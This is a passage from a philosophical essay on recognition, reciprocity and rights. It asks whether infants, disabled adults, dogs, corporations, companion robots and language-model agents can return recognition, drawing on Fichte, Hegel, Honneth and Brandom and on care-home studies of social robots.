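# Reciprocity, mutual recognition and rights when some members of social life cannot reciprocate

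## What recognition and reciprocity are, and who cannot return them

Recognition, in social and political philosophy, means taking someone to have a certain standing, such as that of a free agent, and treating them accordingly. Johann Gottlieb Fichte and G. W. F. Hegel gave the idea its modern form in Germany around 1800, and many philosophers since have argued that being a self, living under norms, being a person or having rights depends on people recognising one another. The usual model is of two competent adults, each able to return what the other gives. Much of social life does not fit this model. Parents talk to newborns, people share their homes with dogs, customers quarrel with companies, and some people now spend their days with machines that talk. In each of these pairs one party may be unable to return recognition, and it is not obvious which of the theories still hold in such cases,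 or in what form.

The radio journalist Dukakis (2025), in *Denver researchers say robot companions can improve senior citizens' quality of life*, reported that a robot called Ryan spent two months in Steve Auten's room at a retirement home outside Denver. It said good morning to him by name whenever he walked in. Auten thought it very polite and felt a special connection to it. Suppose a resident in his position thanked the robot. Thanking someone makes sense if they could have withheld the kindness and understand what thanks are. Ryan probably meets neither condition. The resident would be treating Ryan as a party to an exchange, but it is unclear whether Ryan regards the resident in any way.

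*Can a humanoid social robot stimulate the interactivity of cognitively impaired elderly?* (Tulsulkar, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) describes Nadine, a humanoid robot that held 29 one-to-one sessions with 14 residents of a Singapore nursing home. To let Nadine greet residents by name, the team trained a neural network on ten photographs of each resident. When the network matches a face, it passes the name to the modules that choose Nadine's words and load earlier conversations. The team also configured Nadine to stay positive even when a resident is angry or upset with it, so a resident who insults the robot gets much the same warmth as one who thanks it.

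Residents of another care home encountered the limits of this more directly. *Exploring Human Robot Interaction with the Elderly* (2020) covers ten weeks in which some of them told the robot Pepper how nice it was to have it back, and asked whether it was happy too. Pepper replied that it had not understood and gave the same reply when they asked again, and often they gave up. Most were patient ("the little guy has still to learn", said one), and a caregiver reported that one resident now thought of Pepper as something like a friend. Even the exchanges that went well relied partly on human help, because Pepper often misheard the residents and somebody had to type their answers into the program on a smartphone.

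Such machines are still experimental in most places. Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer’s* (2026) describes French hospitals and care homes testing conversational robots. But social robotics, the field that builds them, has made an old philosophical question practical.

### Recognition, identification and acknowledgment

In everyday English one can recognise a mistake, a face or a government. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition* separates three meanings: grasping something intellectually, identifying something or someone, and acknowledging or respecting another being. Philosophical theories of recognition are mostly about respect for another being.

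Identification is the easiest concept to distinguish from recognition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, one can identify an X as an X without affirming it, whereas recognition involves a positive evaluation of the other for having the feature in question. A passport scanner identifies travellers in this sense, and Nadine identifies residents in the same sense. The dispute about Nadine is whether it does anything more. The positive evaluation can be minimal. A prosecutor who loathes a defendant still recognises him as someone with a right to a lawyer, provided she takes that right seriously in what she does.

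Acknowledgment is harder to define because writers use the word differently. Ikäheimo and Laitinen (2009), in *Analyzing Recognition*, distinguish identification and acknowledgment from the attitudes of recognition that people take towards persons. On their usage, we acknowledge things like norms, values and insights as valid, as when a player acknowledges the offside rule. Laitinen (2011) remarks that debates about recognition often intertwine this acknowledgment of norms with the mutual recognition of agents. Other philosophers speak of acknowledging persons, by which they mean something less than affirming their whole identity. It is clearest to keep "acknowledgment" for norms and reasons and "recognition" for those who have a standing under them. A machine could then follow a rule about consent without recognising anyone whose consent the rule requires.

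The German philosopher Axel Honneth distinguishes three kinds of recognition, which are love, respect and esteem. Ikäheimo (2009), in *A Vital Human Need*, adopts these categories and defines respecting someone as taking them as a co-authority of shared social norms, with a say in what the rules are and whether others have kept them. Respect is the kind of recognition that infants and dogs have most trouble returning. Love, which Ikäheimo defines as caring about someone's well-being for its own sake, seems less demanding, though it too requires some idea of another's good.

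### Mutual recognition, reciprocity and correlativity

Writers on all sides use "reciprocity" loosely, and it covers at least three relations that can come apart.

Reciprocity proper means returning like for like, or owing something on condition that the other side returns it. It requires little more than remembering who did what. When Ann lends Ben a hundred pounds and he pays her back, they reciprocate, even if neither has any regard for the other. Feuding families also reciprocate when they trade blows, often while denying that the other family deserves any consideration.

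In mutual recognition, each party recognises the other and takes the other to be a competent recogniser. Friendship is an example, since a friend's opinion of you matters to you and you expect yours to matter to her. If she falls ill and cannot return a favour for a year, the reciprocity lapses, but the friendship may remain intact. Mutual recognition also requires more than two people being aware of each other. In *Mutual Recognition, Common Knowledge, and Joint Attention*, Gilbert (2007) treats these three phenomena as distinct. Two strangers on a bench, each of whom knows that the other is there and knows that the other knows it, so far have only common knowledge that they are both present.

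According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ikäheimo proposes that recognition occurs when person A takes B to have some attribute, in some dimension of B's personhood, and B takes A to be a relevant judge. The second condition makes recognition mutual. A king who threatens to punish any subject who fails to honour him receives nothing of worth, because his subjects do not honour him freely. Residents who met the robot Pepper were divided on a similar point. One told the researchers that of course it had its own character. Another asked whether its behaviour depended on how one adjusted it, and someone who thinks that way will find it hard to count the robot as a judge of anything. On Ikäheimo's formula, praise from Pepper could not amount to recognition for that resident, even if the robot had meant it.

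Correlativity is a logical relation between claims and duties, which the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld set out in 1913. Saying that X has a claim against Y that Y do something means that Y has a duty to X to do it. In Hohfeld's own example, if X has a right that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty to X to stay off. The two statements describe the same relation, as "Ann is Ben's mother" and "Ben is Ann's son" do. Lawyers also use "right" for liberties, powers and immunities, but Hohfeld gave each of those its own counterpart, and only claims pair with duties. Correlativity puts X under no duty, so if an infant has a claim against her parents to be fed, it implies only that they have a duty to feed her.

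The slogan "no rights without duties" gets much of its appeal from blurring this distinction. It can mean that nobody has a claim unless somebody else has a duty, which is true by Hohfeld's definition. It can also mean that nobody has a claim unless he bears duties himself. This second meaning is a substantive thesis that would leave the infant without claims, and correlativity cannot provide the argument it needs.

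### Narrow and wide recognition

On the narrow concept of recognition, only those who can recognise others can be recognised themselves, which raises the question of whether anyone can recognise an infant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists of recognition hold some version of this view because they take recognition to be a relation between persons. A recogniser must be able to realise that the other is free and equal, and that recognition between them places both under obligations, so that they can hold each other to account. The philosopher Särkelä, drawing on Hegel's account of mastery and servitude, gives a strict version of the narrow view, in which a relation of recognition requires the attitudes of both parties towards each other.

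The wide concept drops the requirement, so anything of value can receive recognition, through regard that is adequate to what it is. *On the Scope of 'Recognition'* (Laitinen, 2010) explains the appeal of both concepts through two insights. The mutuality-insight is that your view of me counts as recognition only if I recognise you as someone whose view can count. The adequate-regard insight is that people want others to treat them in light of all their relevant features, and being a recogniser is only one of these. Beings that recognise nobody also have relevant features. An animal can be in pain, for example, and people can respond to that pain well or badly whether or not the animal understands it as a response.

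Laitinen's solution is to separate recognising someone from successfully giving and getting recognition. The mutuality condition applies only to the giving and getting, so one-way recognition remains possible. A nurse recognises a woman with advanced dementia when she explains what she is about to do and waits for any sign of reluctance. Whether the woman gets recognition, in the sense that could support her self-respect, depends on what she can still take in. A defender of the narrow concept would say the nurse shows care or consideration rather than recognition, but could agree entirely about what the nurse ought to do.

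So the choice is partly about words, but it does harm when someone makes it without saying so. If a philosopher argues that every person needs recognition in order to be a person, and means the narrow concept, infants and many disabled adults are excluded from personhood by definition, before anyone has argued that they should be. Laitinen's terminology seems preferable for that reason alone.

Wide recognition expands only the set of those who can receive recognition. Laitinen lists human persons and groups as recognisers. Someone can therefore accept that a newborn can receive recognition without accepting that a robot can give it.

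### Three ways of failing to reciprocate

"Cannot return recognition" hides at least three different failures:

- **No return.** The party does nothing that answers how others treat it.
- **Return without grasp.** Behaviour answers behaviour, a smile for a smile or a greeting for a greeting, but the party does not take the other to have any standing.
- **Grasp without experience.** The party tracks the other's standing and acts on it, for instance by stopping because the other has a right to refuse, but it has no conscious experience.

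Grasp consists of several abilities. In *Philosophical and Cognitive Perspectives on Recognition and Persons*, Visala names shared intentionality (forming aims together), second-person attention (attending to someone as a "you") and theory of mind (attributing beliefs and wishes to others) among the capacities behind it. A creature might have one of these and lack the rest, so the last two failures are hard to separate in practice.

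It is also debatable whether a being that understands others without conscious experience fails to recognise them. The American philosopher Robert Brandom defines recognising someone as taking her to be the subject of commitments and entitlements, a definition that does not mention feeling. But if recognition must be a conscious attitude, tracking those commitments and entitlements correctly is not enough.

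The table places six cases.

| Case | Returning behaviour | Grasp of the other's standing | Conscious experience | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | Very little | No | Very probably | No return, for now (disputed) |
| Adult with a profound cognitive disability | Varies from person to person | Often hard to tell | Yes | No return, or return without grasp (disputed) |
| Dog | Plenty | Partial at most | Almost certainly | Return without grasp (disputed) |
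| Corporation | Plenty | Yes, if it is an agent | None apart from its members' | Grasp without experience (disputed) |
| Companion robot | Some, triggered by cues | No sign of it | No sign of it | Return without grasp (disputed for future designs) |
| Language-model agent | Plenty, mostly in words | Disputed | Disputed | Return without grasp, or grasp without experience (disputed) |

A newborn cries and others respond, but she is not responding to anyone's standing. How soon this changes is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most theories of recognition discuss parents and babies, and that on one line of thought a baby already learns to recognise the people she is attached to as intelligible, autonomous beings. If that is right, she no longer belongs in this row of the table within months of birth, long before she could hold anyone to account.

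Adults with profound cognitive disabilities should not all be classed together as able or unable to return recognition. Some turn towards a familiar carer and away from a stranger. Others give few signs that anyone can read, though observers may be failing to understand them. A wrong classification is also more likely to last for these adults than for a newborn, whose behaviour will soon reveal the mistake.

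The Hegelian literature usually uses the dog as its example of a creature that cannot recognize others. Ikäheimo describes an animal that sees everything as either desirable or to be avoided, and other animals as prey, predators or competitors. He presents this as Hegel's ideal type, and few dogs fit it. A dog that waits for permission before it eats responds to something more than hunger. People disagree about whether it takes its owner to be entitled to forbid it to eat, or has only learned what happens when it disobeys.

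Corporations can show much of the behaviour that recognition involves. A company that stops writing to a customer because she has withdrawn her consent changes its conduct because of her right. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that collective agents form their own intentions, since they use procedures to keep their decisions coherent over time. His opponents think that such acts only combine the intentions of individuals. If they are right, it is the staff who recognise the customer's right, and the corporation is not a separate party to classify.

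Brinck and Balkenius (2018), in *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, say that today's sociable robots lack human-like feelings and display cue-based behaviour. That supports putting the companion robot under return without grasp. Yet they also propose building recognition into robots, in the modest sense of acknowledging the other as an individual. They think that gaze, vocalisation and touch, together with mutual imitation, can keep an interaction going without any emotional investment from the user. Someone who accepts this modest account could move a well-designed robot further down the list of failures, or perhaps off it, but the robot would stay where it is on the more demanding account of respect as co-authority.

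Language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, are the hardest to classify. Such an agent can write that a user is entitled to refuse, and then hold off because the user refused. On a functional view, this behaviour looks like grasp. A sceptic will answer that the system has learned from human text what people who grasp such things tend to write and do. Observers also disagree about whether these agents have experience. Anyone who thought a particular system had both grasp and experience would have no reason left to call it non-reciprocating.

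The dog and the companion robot fall under the same heading, but the table's fourth column shows how little that settles. Neglect can make a dog miserable, while nobody has shown that it can do this to a robot like Pepper. Those who cannot return recognition also differ in whether they once could or later will. A newborn will very likely return it one day, a woman with dementia did so for decades, and some people never have and never will. Anyone who makes reciprocity a condition of moral or legal standing has to explain whether past and future ability count, and why.

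### Four kinds of dependence

Philosophers who claim that some feature "depends on recognition" may mean any of four things.

The claim can be developmental, meaning that a being acquires the feature only through others' recognition. Honneth's best-known thesis is of this type. As Ikäheimo summarises it, a person who never experiences love, respect or esteem from others will find it very difficult, if not impossible, to develop trust in herself, self-respect and self-esteem.

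Constitutive dependence is stronger because having the feature consists at least partly in standing in relations of recognition. The chair of a chess club, for example, stops being chair when the members stop taking her as such under their rules. Ikäheimo makes a claim of this type about persons. He argues that being a person in the full-fledged sense requires certain psychological capacities and also the status that others give by respecting and loving one. What is wrong with denying someone recognition depends on whether recognition responds to features that are already there or generates them, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the contrast between knowing persons and making them. If recognition responds to existing features, hospital staff who ignore a disabled patient have got something wrong about her. But if it generates those features, the staff have withheld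 part of what would have made her a person, which makes it harder to say whom they have wronged.

Evidential dependence concerns only what others can know. It means that we can tell a being has the feature only from how it treats us. For example, a paralysed patient who is awake but cannot signal is still conscious, even though her doctors may have no way to find out.

Under conditional dependence, we owe a certain treatment only to those who return it, as in a ceasefire. Recognition need not be conditional in this way. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Recognition and the Human Life-Form* sets out Ikäheimo's later classification, which includes both conditional attributions of authority and an unconditional attitude of respect.

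An argument for one of these claims does not establish another, as an example shows. Suppose a girl acquires self-respect because her parents listen to her and treat her word as worth something, and she could not have acquired it any other way. Her self-respect is then developmentally dependent on their recognition. At thirty she is in a prison whose guards deny her any standing, yet she keeps her self-respect, so it did not consist in the guards' recognition or in anyone else's at the time. A fellow prisoner who has never dealt with her sees her refuse to inform on others and reasonably concludes that she has self-respect, without having to learn it from how she treats him. Her parents also owed her their attention before she could return it. The developmental claim even counts against the conditional one, because if parents owed recognition only to those who already return it, no child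 would be owed the start that, on Honneth's account, every child needs.

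## Whether being a self requires recognition by another

Self-respect presupposes a self, and Fichte thought that a person needs other people even to have one. This is surprising because, in a draft letter of 1795 quoted in *Fichte, Hegel, and the Life and Death Struggle*, he wrote that the first principle of his philosophy presents man "as a self-sufficient being". A year later he published *Foundations of Natural Right According to the Principles of the Wissenschaftslehre* (*Wissenschaftslehre*, roughly "doctrine of science", was his name for his system). The book argues that a human being becomes one only among other human beings.

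Fichte has a fairly demanding conception of the self. Clarke (2009), in *Fichte and Hegel on Recognition*, describes it as practical self-consciousness, the capacity to conceive of oneself as a free agent who determines what she does. According to *Check and Summons (Anstoß and Aufforderung)*, Fichte holds that a rational being comes to think of objects when its activity meets a bare resistance, but first becomes aware of its own capacity to choose when something calls on it to choose. A newborn might then have plenty of experience before she is a self in this sense. Fichte sometimes makes the stronger claim that all consciousness becomes possible only through self-consciousness, which, taken literally, would leave newborns and dogs with no experience at all. The narrower claim about practical self-consciousness is more believable, though still bold.

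### The regress and what ends it

Fichte's argument in §3 runs roughly as follows.

1. To comprehend an object, a rational being must at the same moment credit itself with efficacy, the power to change things by its own choice.
2. To credit itself with efficacy, it must already have comprehended, at an earlier moment, some object for that efficacy to work on.
3. By step 1, comprehending that earlier object also required it to credit itself with efficacy, which by step 2 required a still earlier object, and so on without end.
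4. Self-consciousness could therefore never begin, unless at some moment the object that the subject comprehends is its own efficacy.
5. An object constrains whoever comprehends it, whereas efficacy is free. A call upon the subject to act freely combines the two, and Fichte thinks that nothing else does.

Before a child can think that she can bang a spoon on the table, she needs to have noticed the spoon as something separate from her. But on Fichte's view, she notices it as separate only because it limits what she does, so she already needs some idea of herself as doing things. Each thought seems to need the other first. Fichte considers one solution, that she begins with a general idea of being able to act, directed at nothing in particular. He rejects it because we form general ideas by abstracting from particular cases, and she has not had a particular case yet.

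Now suppose that her father holds out his hand and asks for the spoon. She did not choose to hear this, so it constrains her as any object would. But she also understands from it that something is up to her. Fichte calls such a request a summons (*Aufforderung*). Refusing fits Fichte's argument as well as complying does, since a child who understands the request and keeps the spoon has chosen between acting and not acting.

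It is less clear why only a call from someone else would do. Suppose that some months earlier the same child, alone in her room, kicks in her cot and makes the mobile above her swing. She sees a movement that is also her own doing. Fichte's best reply is probably that she sees an effect but not a choice, since the kick may have been a reflex and the mobile would have swung in the same way. A request presents the act before it happens, as something she could also leave undone. That difference is real, but the argument looks weakest in assuming that no child could notice her own power to refrain until somebody asked her for something.

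Recent readers disagree about how much of Fichte's argument about the summons works. McNulty (2016), in *Transcendental Philosophy and Intersubjectivity*, defends both the problem and the solution. The problem is that agency and cognition depend on each other so closely that neither could be exercised for the first time. A summons breaks this circle because it constrains the subject as an independent object does, while leaving the subject free to decide. Kosch (2021), in *Fichte on Summons and Self-Consciousness*, objects that existing interpretations either have poor support in the text or make the thesis trivial or implausible. On her reading, reflective self-consciousness arises when agents try to coordinate their actions on the spot. This claim is more modest and doesn't obviously require a teacher and a pupil.

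### From a summons to mutual recognition

Fichte next argues that the child must conclude that the request comes from a free and rational being. A request has a point only if its hearer can understand it and is free to act on it. Whoever makes it must therefore at least suppose that the child can understand and choose, which requires having the concepts of reason and freedom. Only an intelligence can have concepts, and Fichte thinks an intelligence must be free.

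He recognizes the obvious objection that an observer can find a purpose in almost any event, and may have supplied that purpose herself. He therefore proposes the criterion that an effect must have a rational cause if its only possible purpose is to produce knowledge in someone. A thunderstorm may teach a walker to turn back earlier next time, but it does not occur in order to teach him. A request meets the criterion because it makes no sense except as something for its hearer to understand.

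In §4 Fichte adds that the caller limits his own freedom. The father could have grabbed the spoon, but he asked for it and left the decision to his daughter because he supposed that she might be free too. Fichte treats "the moderation of force by means of concepts" as the only unmistakable sign of a free being. Any display of force might come from mechanical nature, such as a river, which can knock a child over but can't hold back because she is still crossing.

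The daughter must then recognise her father in return. When he asked, he judged only that she might be rational, which Fichte calls a problematic judgement. On Clarke's reconstruction, this judgement becomes certain, or "categorical", only if she shows that she takes her father to be free as well, by leaving him room to act. If she does not, he may withdraw the recognition he gave provisionally. Fichte concludes that neither can recognise the other unless both do. He builds a theory of rights on this, in which a person's rights lapse if he does not return recognition.

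The argument up to this point proves less than that. The girl could understand the request perfectly and throw the spoon at her father's head. By Fichte's own account of refusal, she would have exercised her freedom, but she would hardly have left her father room to act. In *Fichte's Voluntarism*, Ware distinguishes passive recognition, or grasping that a rational being is addressing you, from active recognition, or treating that being as free. Understanding a summons takes only passive recognition. Ware argues that understanding it gives the girl no reason to enter into community with her father, and Fichte himself calls such a community arbitrary or optional.

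Ware discusses two attempts to deal with the gap. Frederick Neuhouser thinks Fichte changed his mind in the course of the book and in the end claimed only that self-consciousness requires an original summons, not lasting relations of right. Paul Franks thinks the two halves fit together, because relations of right, once people choose them, have the same structure as the first exchange. But a shared structure is not a reason to choose such relations, so Ware seems right that the gap remains.

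The gap helps the case of those who cannot reciprocate. If recognition were impossible until both sides gave it, no upbringing could begin. Ikäheimo, in a chapter of Seelmann and Zabel's *Autonomie und Normativität* (2014), resolves the apparent circle by distinguishing potential from actual freedom. The father addresses someone who could become free, and his address helps her become so. On this reading, to summon a child is to invite her to share authority over how the two of them deal with each other. The theory is famous for its mutuality, but it starts from one-way recognition of an agent who does not reciprocate.

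Ikäheimo also notes that not every human infant is even potentially rational. A parent often cannot know at the start whether a child is, and a summons to a child who is not still makes sense as an attempt. But Fichte's argument does not address what the parent should do once it is clear that the child will never answer.

### Hegel's encounter between equals

Hegel adopted Fichte's idea but replaced the adult and child with two equals. In *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), he says that self-consciousness exists for another self-consciousness and "only by being acknowledged". When recognition is fully mutual, each party's act is as much the other's doing as its own, and both recognise that their recognition is mutual. According to the paragraph summaries in Marxists Internet Archive's *Hegel-by-HyperText Resources*, recognition first appears in a one-sided form, in which one party only recognises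 and the other is only recognised.

The one-sided form of recognition results from a fight between two self-conscious beings, each sure of its own standing and unwilling to grant the other's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each risks its life to prove that its standing as a free being matters more to it than any animal desire, including the desire to stay alive. If one of them dies, the survivor has nobody left to recognise him. If one gives in to save his life, he becomes the bondsman and the other becomes the lord.

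The lord now has someone who obeys him and calls him free. But he despises the bondsman for having preferred life to freedom and does not consider him a competent judge, so the bondsman's praise is worthless to him. Demanding more praise would not help. To get recognition he could value, the lord would have to treat the bondsman as free, and then he would no longer be his lord. Hegel's solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises it, is an institutional order of rights in which people recognise one another as equals.

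The lord does gain something, since the bondsman's work feeds him. He also seems to know that he can choose, since he gives orders and could refrain from giving them. If self-consciousness meant only awareness of one's own agency, he would have it. He lacks confirmation of his picture of himself as an independent being with authority over others, and this picture is partly false, because he depends on the bondsman's work. Hegel's argument is much stronger as an argument about standing than about having a self in the first place. Even the two fighters, before anyone has recognised either of them, must have some conception of their own standing in order to risk death for it. A defender can answer that Hegel is describing how an incomplete self-consciousness becomes a complete one, but then recognition completes a self that already exists.

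The bondsman has better prospects than the lord. Hegel writes in *Lordship and Bondage* that the truth of the independent consciousness is the consciousness of the bondsman. The lord only consumes things, while the bondsman has to work on objects that resist him, and he comes to see his own mind in the shape he gives them, though nobody recognises him for it. Hegel does not think work alone would have been enough, since the fear the bondsman felt in the fight also plays a part. Still, some of the bondsman's self-awareness comes from his dealings with things, which lends a little support to the example of the child with the mobile.

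Ikäheimo calls Fichte's model asymmetric, because an adult who is already free brings up an infant who is not, and Hegel's symmetric, because both parties start equally primitive and develop together. Either model can be adjusted to fit other cases, but they treat a party that does not reciprocate very differently. Fichte's infant is unable to return recognition, and the adult loses nothing by giving it, because his own freedom doesn't depend on the infant's response. Hegel's lord is able to return recognition but refuses. His refusal undermines the recognition he receives from the bondsman, who is competent to give it but whom the lord does not treat as competent. The lord's failure therefore doesn't show that nobody can gain anything from dealing with an infant.

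### Who summoned the first human being

Fichte asks who summoned the first human being, if every human being needs someone to summon her. He reasons that a first human couple must have been brought up by someone, and that no human could have done it. He concludes that a rational being of another kind raised them until humans could bring up one another. He says that a spirit took them into its care, as an old and venerable document relates, evidently meaning the Book of Genesis.

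The spirit that Fichte says summoned the first humans would itself seem to need a summons. His theorem covers only finite rational beings, so he can exempt the spirit if it is not finite. But he then has to allow that some free being needs no recognition, and his account of the human mind depends on that first summons, for which he has no independent evidence.

Most readers today would prefer a gradual answer. There need not have been a first human being, only a long line of ancestors who each asked a little more of their young than their own parents had asked of them. A mother who holds out food and waits is doing more than feeding her child, but perhaps less than summoning it. Fichte's proof does not allow such intermediate cases, because the regress stops only when the subject grasps its own freedom, and a half-understood summons would not stop it. Someone who accepts the gradual account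 can keep Fichte's idea as a hypothesis about how this capacity arose, but must give up the claim that he proved it. Hegel's equals avoid the problem because neither has to be a self before the other. Kosch's coordinating agents also avoid it if two creatures trying to move the same log can work out for themselves that each is waiting for the other to decide.

Fichte also disliked the thought that a person's rationality might depend on someone else's good will, which would make her the accidental result of another person, who was the accidental result of yet another. As Ikäheimo shows, he therefore wanted something to compel adults to summon children. He tried both logical consistency and a natural response to the sight of a human body. But an adult who believes that an infant is potentially rational and ignores her may be cruel without making a logical mistake. And if the sight of her caused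 the adult to summon her, the adult would not be free in Fichte's strict sense, in which nothing outside a person causes her acts. Fichte answers that the adult inwardly imitates the child's influence and so moves himself, but then it is again up to the adult whether to summon her.

Hegel drops this strict idea of freedom and holds that people are free in their close relationships when they can find themselves in what determines them. It seems better to accept the contingency, because children do depend on the good will of adults, and some adults fail them.

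### Development or conditions of possibility

The argument can be read as a description of how children become selves or as a claim about what self-consciousness requires in any being. Fichte treats it as both. He equates the summons with upbringing (*Erziehung*), but he also claims to have demonstrated his conclusion from the concept of a human being, without relying on experience. *Fichte's Developmental View of Self-Consciousness* bases its interpretation on his remarks about child rearing. It distinguishes elementary recognition, through which a child becomes able to respond to reasons, from political recognition, through which she comes to respect other people's rights. McNulty defends the argument as an account of the conditions that make self-consciousness possible.

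These two versions need different tests. A single child who became aware of her own freedom without being addressed by anyone would refute the developmental claim, at least as a universal one. The claim about possibility is doubtful if we can even describe such a being coherently. Suppose an adult physically identical to an ordinary woman came into existence by chance last night. This morning she wonders whether to get up. Nobody has ever summoned her, though she seems to remember a childhood in which people did. If she really is wondering, then an actual summons is not necessary for self-consciousness as such. A defender could reply that her thoughts have no content because they lack the right history. That may be true, but showing it would require a theory of meaning, which the regress argument doesn't provide.

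Even if self-consciousness is possible only through recognition by another, that recognition might be needed only at the start. A builder needs a wooden frame to hold up an arch only until its two halves support each other. Fichte's regress concerns how self-consciousness can begin. Once the summons has given the thread of consciousness a place to attach, he says, it may well extend to other objects without difficulty. A sailor alone on an island for ten years still knows that he can light a fire or leave it for tomorrow. So the regress argument, even if it succeeds, supports developmental dependence, and constitutive dependence needs a separate argument.

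### A child and a talking device

Suppose that a girl called Mia grows up with adults who feed and wash her efficiently but never offer her anything and then wait for her answer. The waiting matters because parents can also summon a child without words. A father who holds out a spoon until his daughter opens her mouth leaves something for her to decide. In Mia's life, only a talking device makes offers and waits for her answer. Each morning it asks whether she wants the red cup or the blue one, and it waits. If she pushes both away, it tells her that she need not drink yet. It also controls the playroom door, which it opens whether or not she has done as it asked. It composes its own sentences and remembers her choices, but it has no experience of any kind.

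In content, its question meets Fichte's criterion for a summons as well as any parent's would. Mia hears the question without having chosen to, and she understands that the choice of cup is hers. The question's only evident purpose is for her to understand it and decide.

It is harder to decide whether the device limits itself. It could keep the door shut but does not, and it adjusts what it does to what Mia wants. Clarke points out that recognition in the *Foundations* governs observable conduct and is not a moral attitude, so an agent who respects someone's freedom out of pure self-interest still satisfies it. The device's lack of good will therefore does not disqualify it. But Fichte also requires that it moderate its force freely and by means of concepts, and he says that a being cannot determine itself to act without being conscious of doing so. A device with no experience cannot meet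 that condition, unless "conscious" means something purely functional. Unlike the adults Fichte worries about, the device never neglects Mia, but this is because its makers built it to address her every day, so its attention is not a free act in his sense.

So by Fichte's standards the device is not a summoner, although it passes every test that Mia could apply. Altman (2018), in *Fichte's Practical Response to the Problem of Other Minds*, quotes a remark from Fichte's early writings that experience can show us at most effects which resemble those of rational causes. Altman also recalls that the novelist Jean Paul mocked Fichte's philosophy for turning other people into a "dead wax museum of human forms". Mia's situation is similar, except that the device talks. If she becomes aware of her own freedom in this situation, then believing oneself summoned is enough, even without an actual summoner.

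The most natural reply for a defender of Fichte is that the real summoner is whoever made the device, much as a dead grandmother can ask a child a question through a letter. This works for a recording, but no engineer wondered which cup Mia would like, and a device that composes its own sentences may produce questions that nobody foresaw. Altman notes that Fichte elsewhere allows a summons to come from "a general mass of rational beings", and a machine that learned to talk from human speech could perhaps pass on such a summons. This would preserve a link between Mia and other people, but it would not give her the relation in §4 of the *Foundations*, where one particular individual recognises another and is recognised in return.

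Fichte's text suggests another reply. He says that nobody could wrongly infer a rational cause unless such inferences were sometimes correct. This is plausible for humanity as a whole, since a machine would have no speech to imitate if people had never addressed one another. It is less plausible for each child, because someone can acquire the idea of a friend from stories about people who never existed, and Mia might similarly acquire the idea of a free being from a device that is not one.

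The outcome may also depend on whether a summons is an invitation or a demand. Giladi (2023), in *Does contemporary recognition theory rest on a mistake?*, reports that Allen Wood leans towards understanding it as an invitation and that Honneth firmly does so. Giladi argues that it is a demand, which draws attention to our responsibilities towards vulnerable agents. His example is someone who says "Get off my foot!" The hearer can ignore this, but it puts more pressure on her than a wedding invitation does. The device can make offers, but if it tells Mia that she is hurting it, it is saying something false, because nothing can hurt it. On Giladi's view, then, she has never had a genuine summons. Yet if she believes the device and stops, she has weighed a reason and decided, which is all the regress argument requires.

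Perhaps Mia would not develop normally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychological findings suggest that a child's brain can develop cognitively only if she can form an emotional attachment to her main carers. Whether a child could form such an attachment to a device is an empirical question, but no ethical experiment could raise a child as Mia was raised to test it. If a child could not, that would be an important fact about human infants, but it would not show that Fichte had derived the need for a conscious summoner from the concept of a free being.

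The example weakens the claim of developmental dependence but does not refute it. Mia needs something to address her in a way she can take as leaving the decision to her, but the argument does not show that whatever addresses her must recognise her. The example weakens the claim of evidential dependence more. Fichte treated self-limitation as an unmistakable sign of freedom, but every day Mia sees what looks like self-limitation in something that is not free. She may still treat such behaviour as evidence of freedom, as long as she accepts that she could be wrong.

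Suppose Mia does find out, at fifteen. She can still refuse the blue cup and knows that she can, so her awareness of her own freedom did not consist in the device's recognition. But she also believed that the device regarded her as someone with a say, and it never did. Unlike Hegel's lord, who refused to count a competent recogniser as a judge, Mia gave full weight to the judgement of a device that was incapable of judging. If having standing with someone consists in being recognised by them, she never had any standing with the device, however much her conversations with it helped to make her a self.

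## Whether norms exist only among those who recognise one another

Mia lacked something normative with the device. A fallen tree can keep people out of a park, but only someone with authority can forbid them to enter, and only someone responsible for obeying does wrong by going in. Neo-Hegelian philosophers, above all Brandom, hold that authority and responsibility of this kind exist only because people take one another to have them. This thesis of constitutive dependence applies to promises, offices and laws, which all involve authority and responsibility. On Brandom's view it also applies to saying anything at all, since whoever makes a claim becomes answerable for it.

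### Whose attitude makes a commitment

Brandom (2015), in *From Subordination, through Autonomy, to Mutual Recognition*, credits Immanuel Kant with the idea that selves are first of all normative subjects, beings that can undertake responsibilities and exercise authority. He distinguishes normative statuses from normative attitudes. Suppose Ruth tells her neighbour Tom that she will open the village library on Saturday. Her commitment is a status, and she and Tom each have the attitude of taking her to be committed. Brandom asks how the attitudes could produce the status.

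Ruth's attitude alone is not enough to bind her to her promise. If she were committed only for as long as she thought she was, she could release herself on Saturday morning by changing her mind, and a promise she can drop at will does not bind her. She would also decide what counts as keeping it, so unlocking the door at midnight would be good enough if she thought it was.

Tom's attitude alone can't commit Ruth either. If it could, the village could commit her to running the library for life without her saying a word. She would then have responsibilities and no authority, which Brandom's title calls subordination. On the model of mutual recognition, Ruth has the authority to decide whether to promise, Tom has the authority to hold her to her promise, and each has to acknowledge the other's authority.

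The argument that statuses cannot come from other people's attitudes alone is more convincing for responsibilities than for entitlements. Giving Ruth duties without asking her ignores her authority over her own life. But if the village takes a newborn to be entitled to food, it ignores nobody's authority, and the newborn need not agree. So the argument does not rule out entitlements that a community gives to members who recognise no one.

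One-way authority is defective for a different reason. Hegel's lord, whom Brandom calls the master, cannot get authority from people whose judgement he dismisses.

In *Modernity and Language*, Brandom separates the claim that statuses depend on attitudes from the stronger claim that attitudes institute them. When subjects demand that a king justify his rule, his authority comes to depend on what they think of his reasons, but it does not follow that their attitudes create it. He appeals to mutual recognition to support the stronger claim.

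### From hunger to self-recognition

Brandom (2007), in *The structure of desire and recognition*, tries to derive all this from animal desire. A hungry animal treats a thing as food by eating it. The animal can be wrong, because what it eats may not relieve its hunger, so what the thing is for the animal can already differ from what it really is. But there are no norms yet, since hunger simply drives the animal to eat.

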